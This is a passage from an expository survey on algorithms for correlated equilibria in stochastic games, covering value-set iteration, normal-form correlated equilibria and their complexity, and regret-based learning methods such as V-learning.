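MacDermed and colleagues compared the two algorithms on games with random rewards and transitions. By default, the games had ten states and two players with two actions each, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. QPACE was about 240 times faster on these default games. Both algorithms' running times grew in proportion to the number of states, so QPACE kept this advantage in larger state spaces.

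QPACE's speed advantage over the older algorithm grew with the number of players, because the number of corners of a typical set grows exponentially while the number of half-spaces grows only polynomially. QPACE's running time still grows exponentially, because the number of joint actions does. The older algorithm was faster at very high precision, because it stores only the corners a set has, while QPACE always uses every direction.

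MacDermed and colleagues attribute the speed-up to averaging over next states faster, solving programs with a single objective, not having to compute corners, and reusing old solutions. Reusing old solutions alone cut the time per round from 1.5 seconds to 0.2 seconds after the tenth round.

Mac Dermed and Isbell call their set-based method overkill for games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed or identical, since ordinary correlated Q-learning is enough there.

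### Value-set iteration

Gan and Majumdar give the most complete analysis of this approach. Their game has $n$ agents and a coordinator, called the principal, who sends the recommendations and has its own reward. The goal is to find the equilibrium that is best for the principal. The principal's reward could represent the players' total payoff or any other objective that can be written as a reward at each step.

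The mediator's promises now depend on both the recommended joint action $a$ and the joint action $b$ that the players took. The vector $w(a,b,s')$ contains the continuation values promised in the next state $s'$. A vector $v$ is achievable in state $s$ exactly when some distribution $p$ and promises $w$ satisfy three constraints.

- **Bellman constraint:** if everyone obeys, the promises add up to $v$:
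$$v = \sum_a p(a)\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(a,a,s')\Big] .$$
- **Incentive constraint:** after any recommendation, obeying is worth at least as much as switching to another action and receiving the promises $w(a,b,s')$ that follow.
- **Onward value constraint:** every promise $w(a,b,s')$, including those made to a player who disobeyed, is achievable in $s'$.

The third constraint makes every threat credible. It also makes the description circular, because the achievable sets appear in their own definition. Let $\Phi$ be the map that takes a guess for all the sets and returns the vectors that satisfy the three constraints with that guess. The achievable sets are a fixed point of $\Phi$.

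$\Phi$ is not a contraction, and it can have several fixed points. In the cooperation game, the set that contains only (0, 0) is one of them. But $\Phi$ is monotone. A larger guess gives the mediator more promises to choose from, so the result cannot shrink. By Tarski's theorem, $\Phi$ therefore has a greatest fixed point, which contains all the others.

That greatest fixed point is the collection of achievable sets. If $v$ belongs to any fixed point, the mediator can produce it with promises from the same fixed point, then produce those promises the same way at the next step, and so on forever. Discounting ensures that the rewards add up to $v$. So every fixed point contains only achievable values, and the greatest one contains all of them.

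To find it, value-set iteration starts with a box large enough to contain every possible value and applies $\Phi$ repeatedly. In each round, the sets shrink or stay the same, and they never lose an achievable value. Gan and Majumdar prove that the sets converge to the sets of achievable values, which are never empty.

Each round of correlated value iteration uses a single continuation value per state, regardless of the players' actions. By monotonicity, if the values begin inside the box, they stay inside the shrinking sets in every later round. The loop can cycle forever, but its values still get closer to the achievable sets. Gan and Majumdar suggest tracking one point per state in this way to find a single equilibrium with little memory. They leave open whether this method could run in time polynomial in the number of agents.

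### Playing from a promise

A history-dependent policy could need a separate distribution for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time. The mediator can avoid writing down all these distributions by remembering only the current state and the values currently promised.

In the cooperation game, suppose the initial promise is (2.5, 1). The mediator solves the program for this promise and makes the recommendations described above. If both players were told to cooperate and did, the new promise is (3, 3), and the mediator recommends cooperation from then on. If player 1 cooperated after being told to defect, the new promise is (0, 0), and the mediator recommends that both defect. In general, the mediator solves one linear program at each step, and the current promise is all it needs to know about the past.

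### The running time and its exponent

The exact sets may take infinitely many rounds to reach, and their descriptions may grow exponentially. Gan and Majumdar therefore place a grid over the space of values. After each round, they expand every set slightly and replace it with the smallest convex set containing the grid points inside it. The algorithm stops when no set loses a grid point. If the final policy may fall short of the best equilibrium by $\epsilon$ and allow players to gain up to $\delta$ by deviating, the grid spacing is

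$$\xi = (1-\gamma)\,\min\{\epsilon,\, \delta/2\} .$$

Each of the $n+1$ values, one per agent and one for the principal, needs its own dimension. With $S$ states, the algorithm takes at most $S\,(1/\xi + 2)^{n+1}$ rounds, since every round before the last removes at least one grid point. The total time is polynomial in the size of the game and in

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon\,\delta\,(1-\gamma)}\Big)^{n+1} .$$

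Values are scaled to lie in an interval of length 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the grid spacing is 0.005. The grid has about 8.2 million points per state for two agents and about $7 \times 10^{13}$ for five. The algorithm solves a linear program for every grid point in every round, whereas QPACE solves one per direction. The result is therefore mainly a proof that the best equilibrium is tractable for a fixed number of agents. Gan and Majumdar report no experiments.

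Their definition uses the weakest of the three measures of approximation discussed earlier, which allows each multiplied incentive constraint to fail by up to $\delta$. But their proof compares Q-values directly, so it also shows that a player can expect to gain at most $\delta$ by deviating after any recommendation.

### Why small violations are necessary

Gan and Majumdar justify the tolerance with an example in which every policy with rational probabilities is far from optimal. Two agents decide in turn whether to enter a final subgame, and the principal gets 1/2 if both enter and −1/2 otherwise. In the final subgame, the principal takes a certain action with probability $x$. A higher $x$ is better for the first agent and worse for the second.

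An agent who stays out plays a separate game against the principal, and the agent's worst outcome in that game is an irrational number. The first agent enters only if $x$ is at least $\sqrt{11/3} - 1 \approx 0.915$, and the second only if $x$ is at most that number, so both enter only if $x$ equals it exactly. A policy that uses only rational numbers cannot set $x$ to exactly that value, so one agent stays out and the principal's value drops by 1, the full range of the scale.

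If we allow small violations of the incentive constraints, a nearby fraction works. But for every fixed $\delta$ below 1, a version of the example has the same gap between rational and irrational policies that violate the constraints by at most $\delta$. Gan and Majumdar therefore allow violations of up to $\delta$ but compare the result with the best exact equilibrium, which allows no violations.

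The paper's introduction also states that without this relaxation, even a constant-factor approximation to the best equilibrium is NP-hard. The theorem in the body, however, is about stationary policies. For some constant $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, finding a stationary policy close to the best is NP-hard even when violations are allowed and there are only two agents and three steps. The same holds for policies that may also depend on time. This theorem therefore supports using policies that remember history. Violations are necessary because of the irrational example.

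The proof encodes a logical formula as a game. The game passes through a state for a random clause and may then reach a state for one of the clause's variables, where the principal can reward either agent but not both. The first agent can move the game there if making the variable true would satisfy the clause, and the second agent can if making it false would. Each agent makes the move only for the reward. A stationary policy must favour the same agent at a variable's state whichever clause the game came from, which amounts to choosing a truth value for the variable. A history-dependent policy can reward whichever agent made the move, so it does not have to find truth values that satisfy the whole formula.

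### What the earlier papers proved

Gan and Majumdar criticise Murray and Gordon for not providing the approximations needed to finish in finite time, and the two later papers for providing them without enough formal analysis to show that the methods are sound.

Mac Dermed and Isbell report that Murray and Gordon proved the exact algorithm correct and convergent in a June 2007 technical report, by showing that the sets start large enough, that they only shrink, that no round discards an achievable value, and that every value left at the end is achievable. Gan and Majumdar also cite that report for the last property.

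Mac Dermed and Isbell then argue that their approximations preserve all four. The first three arguments are brief but convincing. For example, with fixed directions, each boundary can only move inwards. For the fourth, they imagine adding a small bonus to every player's reward in each state, equal to the amount by which that state's set shrank in the last round. The algorithm would have converged exactly on this modified game, so the true values can differ from the computed ones by at most the discounted sum of the bonuses.

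Different points of the same set can shrink by different amounts, so one bonus per state may not be right for all of them. Gan and Majumdar's proof uses the same idea but solves this problem by letting the bonus depend on the whole history. Mac Dermed and Isbell also claim that the number of rounds is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Since a round may move only one part of one state's set, the number of rounds could also grow with the number of states and directions. QPACE's correctness argument relies on the 2009 paper for its convergence and error bounds, so it has the same gaps in its guarantees, but neither paper's experiments suggest that the algorithms usually fail. In the 2009 tests, only the coarsest approximation, with six directions, occasionally did not converge.

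### Turn-taking games

The exponent $n+1$ generally makes value-set iteration impractical for many agents, but Gan and Majumdar remove it when only a fixed number of agents act in each state. An agent who has not acted for a long time has no decision to make now, and because of discounting, errors in its current value matter little for the decisions it made long ago. The algorithm therefore tracks accurate values only for agents who acted in the last $\lambda$ steps, and includes those steps in the state.

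For fixed $\gamma$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the running time is polynomial in the number of agents and the number of states, but the polynomial can be enormous. With the settings used above, $\lambda$ is about 64, so the algorithm distinguishes up to $S^{65}$ sequences of recent states.

*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives a much faster method for two players who take turns for a finite number of steps. It finds an approximately optimal equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each additional digit of accuracy adds only a modest amount of work. The size is the number of states and actions, which can be far smaller than the number of histories. In the paper's example, a version of Nim where players alternately remove one or two matches from a pile of $k$, the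 state is the number of matches left and whose turn it is, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with $k$.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm keeps track of only the best trade-offs between the two players' values that equilibrium allows after each action, which form a curve, instead of the whole set of values. Earlier algorithms stored every turning point of such curves, and in these games there can be exponentially many. The new algorithm computes only the points it needs. To find one, it gives each player's value a weight, finds the best point for those weights by solving corresponding problems at later states, and adjusts the weights by binary search. It saves the answers so that it never solves the same problem twice.

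They also give an exact solution for a version in which one player commits to a strategy and only the other needs an incentive to obey, where the curves are simpler. When both players need incentives, the curves' turning points can be so close together that telling them apart would take exponentially many digits, so the algorithm computes an approximation.

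## What changes if players see their whole recommended plan in advance?

All the methods so far need the mediator throughout the game, because players hear each recommendation only when they reach the state it applies to. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) credits von Stengel and Forges with the general form of this arrangement, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. In the version for Markov games in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022), the mediator sends each player a private message at every stage.

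Sometimes nobody can send messages during play. Heller's *Sequential Correlated Equilibria in Stopping Games* gives the example of stock exchange traders, who can coordinate in advance but have no time to do so while trading. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues imagine a traffic coordinator that sends autonomous vehicles complete routing policies before departure.

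In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) of a Markov game, the mediator draws a complete policy for every player and tells each player their whole policy before the first move. No player can then gain by switching to another policy, including one that depends on the history. This is the one-shot definition with whole policies as the actions. It is stricter than the step-by-step version, because if the mediator revealed the same policies one step at a time, players would know less at each decision and would still have no profitable deviation. A step-by-step equilibrium, however, is not always an NFCE.

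Solving the one-shot linear program directly is rarely possible. With two players, ten states and four actions per player in each state, each player has over a million deterministic stationary policies, so the program would have more than $10^{12}$ unknowns.

### How looking ahead breaks an equilibrium

Anagnostides and colleagues use a two-stage game to show that ordinary backward induction can fail. Player 1 either takes 5/4, which ends the game, or enters a second stage, where both players choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If their choices differ, both get 0.

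Suppose that in the second stage the mediator recommends B to both players or S to both, with probability 1/2 each. This is a correlated equilibrium of the second stage and gives player 1 an average payoff of 3/2. Since 3/2 is more than 5/4, player 1 should enter by backward induction.

This works when recommendations arrive one step at a time. But if player 1 sees the whole plan in advance, they know before deciding whether to enter if the second recommendation is B or S. If it is S, entering is worth only 1, so player 1 takes 5/4 instead. This gains 1/4 half the time, or 1/8 on average, so the policies from backward induction are not an NFCE.

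In some games, revealing the plans in advance rules out an outcome that is better for both players. In the earlier game where two players choose Enter or Stay before the crossing, both can enter and get 5.25 each with step-by-step recommendations. But a player who sees in advance that their plan is "enter, then yield" expects at most $4\tfrac23$ from the crossing and would rather stay out. That leaves "enter, then go", and two players with that plan would collide. Nobody enters in any NFCE of this game, and each player gets 2.

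### Making every recommendation equally good

Looking ahead does no harm if every recommendation a player might hear in a state is worth the same. A constant-expectation correlated equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium $p$ with this property. For each player $i$ there is a number $v_i$ such that, for every recommendation $a_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \;=\; v_i\,P(a_i) ,$$

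where $P(a_i)$ is the total probability of hearing $a_i$. Anagnostides and colleagues trace the idea to work by Sorin in 1998, and note that Heller later used it in stopping games.

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, because players randomise independently and only among best responses, so each player expects the same payoff whichever action is recommended. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player only ever receives one recommendation, so there are no payoffs to compare. The table shows player 1's expected payoff from the second stage of the example under several correlated equilibria.

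| Recommendations | After hearing B | After hearing S | Constant? | Player 1's first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both B or both S, equally likely | 2 | 1 | No | Depends on the recommendation |
| Always both B | 2 | Never heard | Yes | Enter |
| Always both S | Never heard | 1 | Yes | Take 5/4 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes | Take 5/4 |
| Three-way draw | 1 | 1 | Yes | Take 5/4 |

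The three-way draw gives probability 1/3 each to both playing B, both playing S, and each playing their own favourite. It is not a Nash equilibrium, so the new condition allows some correlation. At the crossing, the condition allows no correlation because only the three Nash equilibria satisfy it. In any correlated equilibrium there, a driver who hears "yield" expects at most $4\tfrac23$ and one who hears "go" expects at least $4\tfrac23$, and the two can be equal only in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

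The table also shows that the constant-expectation equilibria do not form a convex set, because "always both B" and "always both S" qualify but their average, in the first row, does not. A single linear program therefore cannot describe them all. The algebra shows this too, because $v_i\,P(a_i)$ is a product of two unknowns and so is not linear.

### A grid of linear programs

Anagnostides and colleagues remove the product by guessing $v_i$. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and try every combination of levels $\ell_i$, one per player, from the grid $0, \eta, 2\eta, \dots, 1$. Once the levels are fixed, the conditions

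$$\ell_i\,P(a_i) \;\le\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \;\le\; (\ell_i+\eta)\,P(a_i)$$

are linear in $p$. Together with the usual incentive and probability constraints, they form a linear feasibility program, which needs no objective. Any solution is an exact correlated equilibrium in which a player's expected payoff varies by at most $\eta$ between recommendations.

The program has a solution for at least one combination of levels. Every game has a Nash equilibrium, and rounding each player's equilibrium payoff down to the grid gives such a combination. The algorithm doesn't have to find the Nash equilibrium, which could be hard to compute.

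The algorithm works backwards from the last step of an $H$-step Markov game whose total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Set the grid width to $\eta = \varepsilon/H$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that a player may gain by deviating.
2. In each state, form the augmented stage game, with the levels already found for the next step as continuation values.
3. Try the combinations of levels until one of the programs has a solution. Keep that solution and its levels.
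4. After processing every state and time step, draw a joint action for each one independently. Give each player the full list of their own actions.

The algorithm keeps the first equilibrium it finds, so the result depends on the search order. In the example, a search from the lowest levels up would stop at or near the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 2/3, so player 1 would take 5/4 instead of entering. A search from the highest levels down for player 1 would find "always both B", and player 1 would enter.

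### Why the draws must be independent

Because the recommendations are independent across states, a player who holds a complete plan learns about the others' actions in a state only from their own recommendation for that state. The player can therefore treat the others as following a fixed Markov policy, and faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

The proof then works backwards. Suppose that, whatever plan a player holds, obeying it from the next step on is worth at least the level $\ell_i$ recorded for the state they reach. The program's lower bound then ensures that obeying from the current step is worth at least the level recorded for the current state. The upper bound limits what the best deviation can add to these levels to $\eta$ per step. Over the whole game, a player can therefore gain at most $H\eta = \varepsilon$ by deviating, even after reading the entire plan.

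This argument fails if the draws for different states are linked. Suppose the players start in a state where each earns 1 if both choose Left or both choose Right, and then move to the B-or-S game. The mediator uses the three-way draw for the B-or-S game. In the first state, it recommends Left to both players if that draw is "both B", and Right to both otherwise. Taken separately, each state has a constant-expectation equilibrium. But if player 1's plan is "Right, then B", player 1 can infer that player 2 will play S, and gains 1 by playing S too.

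Requiring independent draws also excludes some equilibria. In the original example, the mediator could toss a coin. On heads, player 1's plan is "enter, then B" and player 2's is B. On tails, player 1's plan is "take 5/4, then S if you enter anyway" and player 2's is S. The second-stage recommendations are the same fair mixture that failed before, but now neither player can gain by deviating, because player 1's plan says to take 5/4 whenever the second-stage recommendation is S.

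### Running time, and where it becomes hard

With at most $A$ actions per player in each state, the total running time is

$$S\,\Big(\frac{AH}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(n)} ,$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of digits in the input. Here $S$ counts each state once for every time step at which it can occur. For a fixed number of players $n$, this is polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

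The best earlier methods for games with so many policies were practical only for coarse accuracy. A table in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) lists their number of rounds as about $m^{1/\varepsilon}$, where $m$ measures the size of the game, ignoring some smaller factors in the exponent. Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly squares that number, whereas it multiplies the new algorithm's bound by a constant that depends only on the number of players.

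That constant grows quickly, though. With $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the grid has 101 levels. With two players, each state needs at most 10,201 linear programs, but with five players it may need about $10^{10}$.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this growth is hard to avoid as long as the draws are independent across states. Finding an approximate NFCE of this kind is PPAD-hard even in games with only two steps. They prove this in two cases:

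- **Many players:** $n+1$ players, two actions each per state, a compact description of the payoffs, and a tolerance of $1/(3072n)$.
- **Extreme accuracy:** three players, a fixed number of states, and a tolerance so small that the number of digits needed to write it grows with the game.

The proof first shows that constant-expectation equilibria are themselves hard to find. The case with many players starts from a polymatrix game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Let $d$ be how much more a player would get from action 1 than from action 0, given the others' actions. In a new game, action 0 pays $\tfrac12 + \alpha d$ and action 1 pays $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2. A player told to play 1 obeys only if $d$ is at least 0 on average, and a player told to play 0 only if it is at most 0. If a player sometimes hears each recommendation, constant expectation also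 requires

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[d \mid \text{told } 1] \;=\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[d \mid \text{told } 0] .$$

The left side is at least 0 and the right side is at most 0, so both are 0 and the player is indifferent. In a polymatrix game, the average of $d$ depends only on how often each other player takes each action, so it stays the same if the players draw their actions independently with the same frequencies. The result is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with a constant tolerance.

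For two players, the proof adds to each player's payoff a large term that depends only on the opponent's action, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Any recommendation that revealed much about this term would change the player's expected payoff. Since the expected payoff must stay constant, the recommendations can reveal almost nothing about the term. In the games that the proof starts from, this is enough to make the players' separate action frequencies a Nash equilibrium.

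A further construction turns a one-shot game $G$ into a Markov game in which an extra player, the tester, forces every recommendation in $G$ to be worth about the same. First, one of the other players, chosen at random, plays matching pennies against the tester. The chosen player gets 2 if the pennies match, and otherwise the tester gets 2. The game ends if the chosen player chose tails, but if they chose heads, everyone except the tester plays $G$.

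Suppose $G$ is worth 1 to the player on average. In equilibrium the tester plays heads with probability 1/4, which makes heads and tails both worth 1.5 to the player. Suppose also that the player's recommendation in $G$ is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5. A player who sees the plan in advance can choose heads when the recommendation is worth 1.5, for a total of 2, and tails otherwise, for 1.5. The player then averages 1.75, a gain of 0.25, so the plan is not an equilibrium once players can see it.

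These hardness results do not cover mediators who correlate recommendations across states. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether such correlation could lead to a fast algorithm for many players.

### Games with hidden information

The algorithm also requires every player to see the current state. In poker, a bet's value depends on cards the player cannot see and on what earlier bets revealed about them, so the rest of the game cannot be solved separately. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) give methods for such games that run in polynomial time for a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$. Anagnostides and colleagues say it is open whether any method is also polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, even with two players.

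In late November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved that finding an exact NFCE is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game (*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*). The result holds for any number of players, provided they remember everything they have seen and done.

1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a problem in PPAD.
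2. Replace it with a distribution over a short list of joint plans that leaves every player's gain from every deviation unchanged. The length of the list is at most about the square of the number of possible endings of the game.
3. Solve a linear program for new probabilities on the same list that make the equilibrium exact.

The third step works because, for a list this short, the smallest achievable gain from deviating is either 0 or above a threshold computable from the game. If the first step is accurate enough to bring the gain below that threshold, an exact equilibrium must exist on that list.

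Cheval and colleagues also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the answer may use only a limited number of joint plans. In their construction, a public coin toss decides whether the players play a given one-shot game or a matching game with $m$ labels, where one player wants the labels to match and the other does not. In equilibrium, each player must be unable to predict the other's label at all, even after seeing their own whole plan, and this alone requires at least $m^2$ joint plans.

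For a one-shot game with ten actions per player, the construction uses 8,192 labels, which require 67,108,864 joint plans. The limit is 67,256,401, which is so close to that number that the actions in the one-shot game must be almost independent. If that game's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the players' action frequencies form a Nash equilibrium to within about 0.033. A larger limit would allow correlation, and the proof would fail. It is an open question whether finding an NFCE is still PPAD-hard without such a limit.

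*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a wider class of games, in which each player chooses a point in a polytope. Finding a correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard for every fixed polynomial limit on the number of joint strategies, if the tolerance is exponentially small. Strategies in games like poker also form polytopes, but of a special kind that the proof does not cover.

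Finding the best NFCE is provably hard, and no comparable hardness result is known for finding an arbitrary one. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proves that deciding whether some NFCE reaches a given total payoff is PSPACE-hard with several players. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Cheval and colleagues report that Horn has since strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption. For several other kinds of correlated equilibrium, the same question is only NP-complete.

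## Can learning dynamics replace the linear program in each state?

The methods so far need someone who knows every player's payoffs and solves for all the players at once. Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium without a joint linear program, by each adjusting their own behaviour from round to round. A quantity called regret links this kind of learning to equilibrium.

### Regret and equilibrium

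Suppose the players repeat a one-shot game for $T$ rounds. A player's external regret is how much more the player would have earned by always playing the best single action, if everyone else had acted as they did. Swap regret is how much more the player would have earned by following the best switching rule, again with everyone else's actions unchanged. An example of a switching rule is "go in every round in which I yielded".

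Let $\bar p(a)$ be the share of rounds in which the players took joint action $a$. Player $i$'s average external regret is

$$\max_{b_i} \sum_a \bar p(a)\,\big[\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\,\big] .$$

This is also the most that player $i$ could gain by committing to a fixed action if a mediator drew from $\bar p$. So if no player's average external regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, $\bar p$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The same argument with switching rules in place of fixed actions shows that low swap regret gives an approximate correlated equilibrium, by the measure that averages over recommendations. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games*, call this a folklore result.

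External regret and swap regret can differ a lot. In Moulin and Vial's three-action game from the first section, players who cycle through the three diagonal cells have negative external regret, because every fixed action would have earned less. But the first player has an average swap regret of 2/3, because they play Bottom instead of Top in every third round.

One simple rule with low external regret is multiplicative weights. After each round, the player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, and rescales:

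$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a_i) \;\propto\; \pi_i^t(a_i)\,e^{\,\eta\,u_i(a_i,\,\pi_{-i}^t)} .$$

Here $u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}^t)$ is the expected payoff of $a_i$ against the others' current strategies, and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose both drivers at the crossing yield with probability 1/2, and $\eta = 0.1$. Yielding has an expected payoff of 4 and going has 3.5, so each driver's new probability of yielding is $1/(1+e^{-0.05}) \approx 0.5125$. In the next round, the expected payoffs are 4.05 for yielding and about 3.59 for going, and the probability of yielding rises to 0.524. With a suitable step size, average external regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, whatever the other players do.

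If both drivers start at 1/2, they approach the mixed Nash equilibrium, with a total payoff of $9\tfrac13$. If the row driver starts at 0.51 instead, the small difference grows until the row driver always yields and the column driver always goes, for a total of 9. Neither run reaches the equilibrium with a total of 10.5 that the linear program selects.

A construction by Blum and Mansour turns low external regret into low swap regret. The player runs a separate learner for each action $a$, and each learner proposes a mixed strategy $q_a$. The player then uses a distribution $\pi$ that satisfies

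$$\pi(b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_a(b) \quad \text{for every action } b ,$$

which is a stationary distribution like those in the existence proof. If the "yield" learner proposes going a third of the time and the "go" learner proposes yielding half the time, the driver yields with probability 3/5. Each learner $a$ receives a share $\pi(a)$ of the payoffs. The learners' earnings then add up to the player's, and the player's swap regret equals the sum of the learners' external regrets.

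### A learner in every state

*Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites a hardness result by Foster and others that limits how far the same idea can be applied to complete policies in a Markov game. Unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm that all the players run independently guarantees low regret in every such game. This holds even if the algorithm's designer knows the game.

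Most recent methods therefore aim directly for an equilibrium of a game with $H$ steps. They give each player a separate learner for every state and time step. Each learner faces an augmented stage game whose payoffs shift as the players change their later behaviour, so its past experience soon becomes outdated if the values change quickly. To prevent this, the methods update values slowly:

$$V_i^{t}(s) = (1-\alpha_t)\,V_i^{t-1}(s) + \alpha_t\,\big[\text{player } i\text{'s expected Q-value in round } t\big], \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t} .$$

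With $H = 10$, $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 in the first round to 0.1 in round 100 and about 0.011 in round 1,000. Huang, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, describe this as a two-timescale method, with fast policy updates and slow value updates. Their own algorithm holds the values fixed during each stage and adapts the stage's length to fluctuations in an aggregate signal, such as total demand.

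The output mixes the policies from all rounds, with weights determined by the value updates. With $H = 2$, the value after three rounds is an average of the results from rounds 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. To obtain this value, the players draw one of the three rounds with these probabilities and use its policies for the first step. If they draw round 2, they then draw round 1 or 2 for the next step, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, because round 2's result used next-step values computed from those two rounds.

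The players share a random seed so that they all draw the same rounds. Given the draw, they act independently, so the seed provides all the correlation. The resulting policy is not Markov, because later draws depend on earlier ones.

### V-learning

These updates still require a player to know the value of each action. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In its algorithm, each player does the following at every step of every episode.

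1. Draw an action from the current strategy for this state and time step, and observe only their own reward and the next state.
2. Move the state's value slightly towards the reward plus the next state's value, with a bonus for states that the player has rarely visited.
3. Pass the same outcome, without the bonus, to a bandit learner, which is a learner that sees the payoff of the chosen action only.

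Correlated Q-learning keeps a Q-value for every joint action, whereas V-learning keeps one value per state and time step, and its players need not see what the others do. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) analyses a similar algorithm in which players do not even know that others exist.

Let $A$ be the largest number of actions of any single player. Ignoring constants and logarithms, V-learning finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium within

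$$\frac{H^5 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With learners that have low swap regret, it finds a correlated equilibrium within $A$ times as many. Suppose ten players have ten actions each in a game with 100 states and ten steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$. The bounds are then $10^8$ and $10^9$ episodes. The earlier method that repeats a backward pass before every episode has a bound of $H^4S^2A^{10}/\varepsilon^2 = 10^{18}$ in this game.

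The saving in memory is smaller. Players must store their past policies to draw from them, which takes up to 100 numbers per episode for each state and time step. After $10^8$ episodes, that is up to $10^{10}$ numbers, as many as a full joint distribution needs. With twenty players, the stored policies take twice as much space, while the joint distribution needs $10^{20}$ numbers.

In two-player zero-sum games, a variant can output a Markov policy instead. The variant never raises its optimistic value estimates, which is safe because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value.

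### How fast the policies approach equilibrium

V-learning's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. Faster rates are possible if an oracle gives each player the expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of their own actions, given the others' current policies. The players then use "optimistic" learning algorithms, which predict that the next payoffs will resemble the last ones. These predictions are more accurate when everyone uses the same steady rule, so regret grows more slowly than against an arbitrary opponent.

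*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* reached a rate of only $T^{-1/4}$ for correlated equilibria and considered only Markov deviations. Cai and colleagues call the resulting equilibrium weaker than theirs, which also rules out profitable deviations that use the history. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025) prove in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* that the two notions coincide when the equilibrium policy is Markov. But the distinction still matters for learning algorithms. A mixture of policies from different rounds is generally not Markov, because past play can reveal which round the players drew.

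Cai and colleagues prove that with $n$ players, none can gain more than

$$8192\,H^{3.5}\,n\,A^3\,\frac{(\log T)^2}{T}$$

by deviating from the mixture after $T$ rounds. Mao and colleagues independently proved a similar rate and also covered coarse correlated equilibria, with a factor of $(\log T)^5$. For the coarse version, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, improve this to

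$$864\,H^{3.5}\,n\,\frac{c\log T + 2\log A + 2}{T}, \qquad c = 70(\log A)^2 + 2\log A + 2 .$$

The new bound grows far more slowly with the number of actions. Increasing $A$ from 2 to 100 multiplies Cai and colleagues' bound by 125,000, but multiplies $c$ by only about 40.

Both bounds have very large constants. For two players with two actions each and ten steps, they guarantee a possible gain of at most 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value) only after about 290 billion rounds for a correlated equilibrium and 4.5 billion for a coarse one. Actual convergence can be much faster. Yorulmaz and Basar tested their algorithm on nine random games with two players, two states, two actions and two steps, and report that the error fell at the predicted rate. Those games are too small to test the improvement for large action sets.

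### Learning compared with linear programming

| | Linear program in each state | Learners in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact, or within the solver's tolerance | Error shrinks roughly like $1/T$ at best |
| Main work per state and round | Solve one program with $A^n$ unknowns | Update $nA$ probabilities, or $nA^2$ for a correlated equilibrium |
| Ten players with ten actions each | $10^{10}$ unknowns | 100 or 1,000 probabilities |
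| Choice of equilibrium | Any linear objective | Depends on the starting point and the learning rule |

For a small game with known rewards and transitions, the linear program is clearly better than learning dynamics. Backward induction solves the ten-step game above exactly with ten linear programs per state, each with four unknowns.

Learning has the advantage when there are many players, provided that they can find the expected payoff of each of their actions. Calculating these expected payoffs from a full payoff table would take as long as reading the table, so players must estimate them by sampling or compute them using the game's structure. The ellipsoid method relies on similar structure and needs less extra computation to reach high accuracy, but V-learning needs only experience of play.

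### Steering the players towards a good equilibrium

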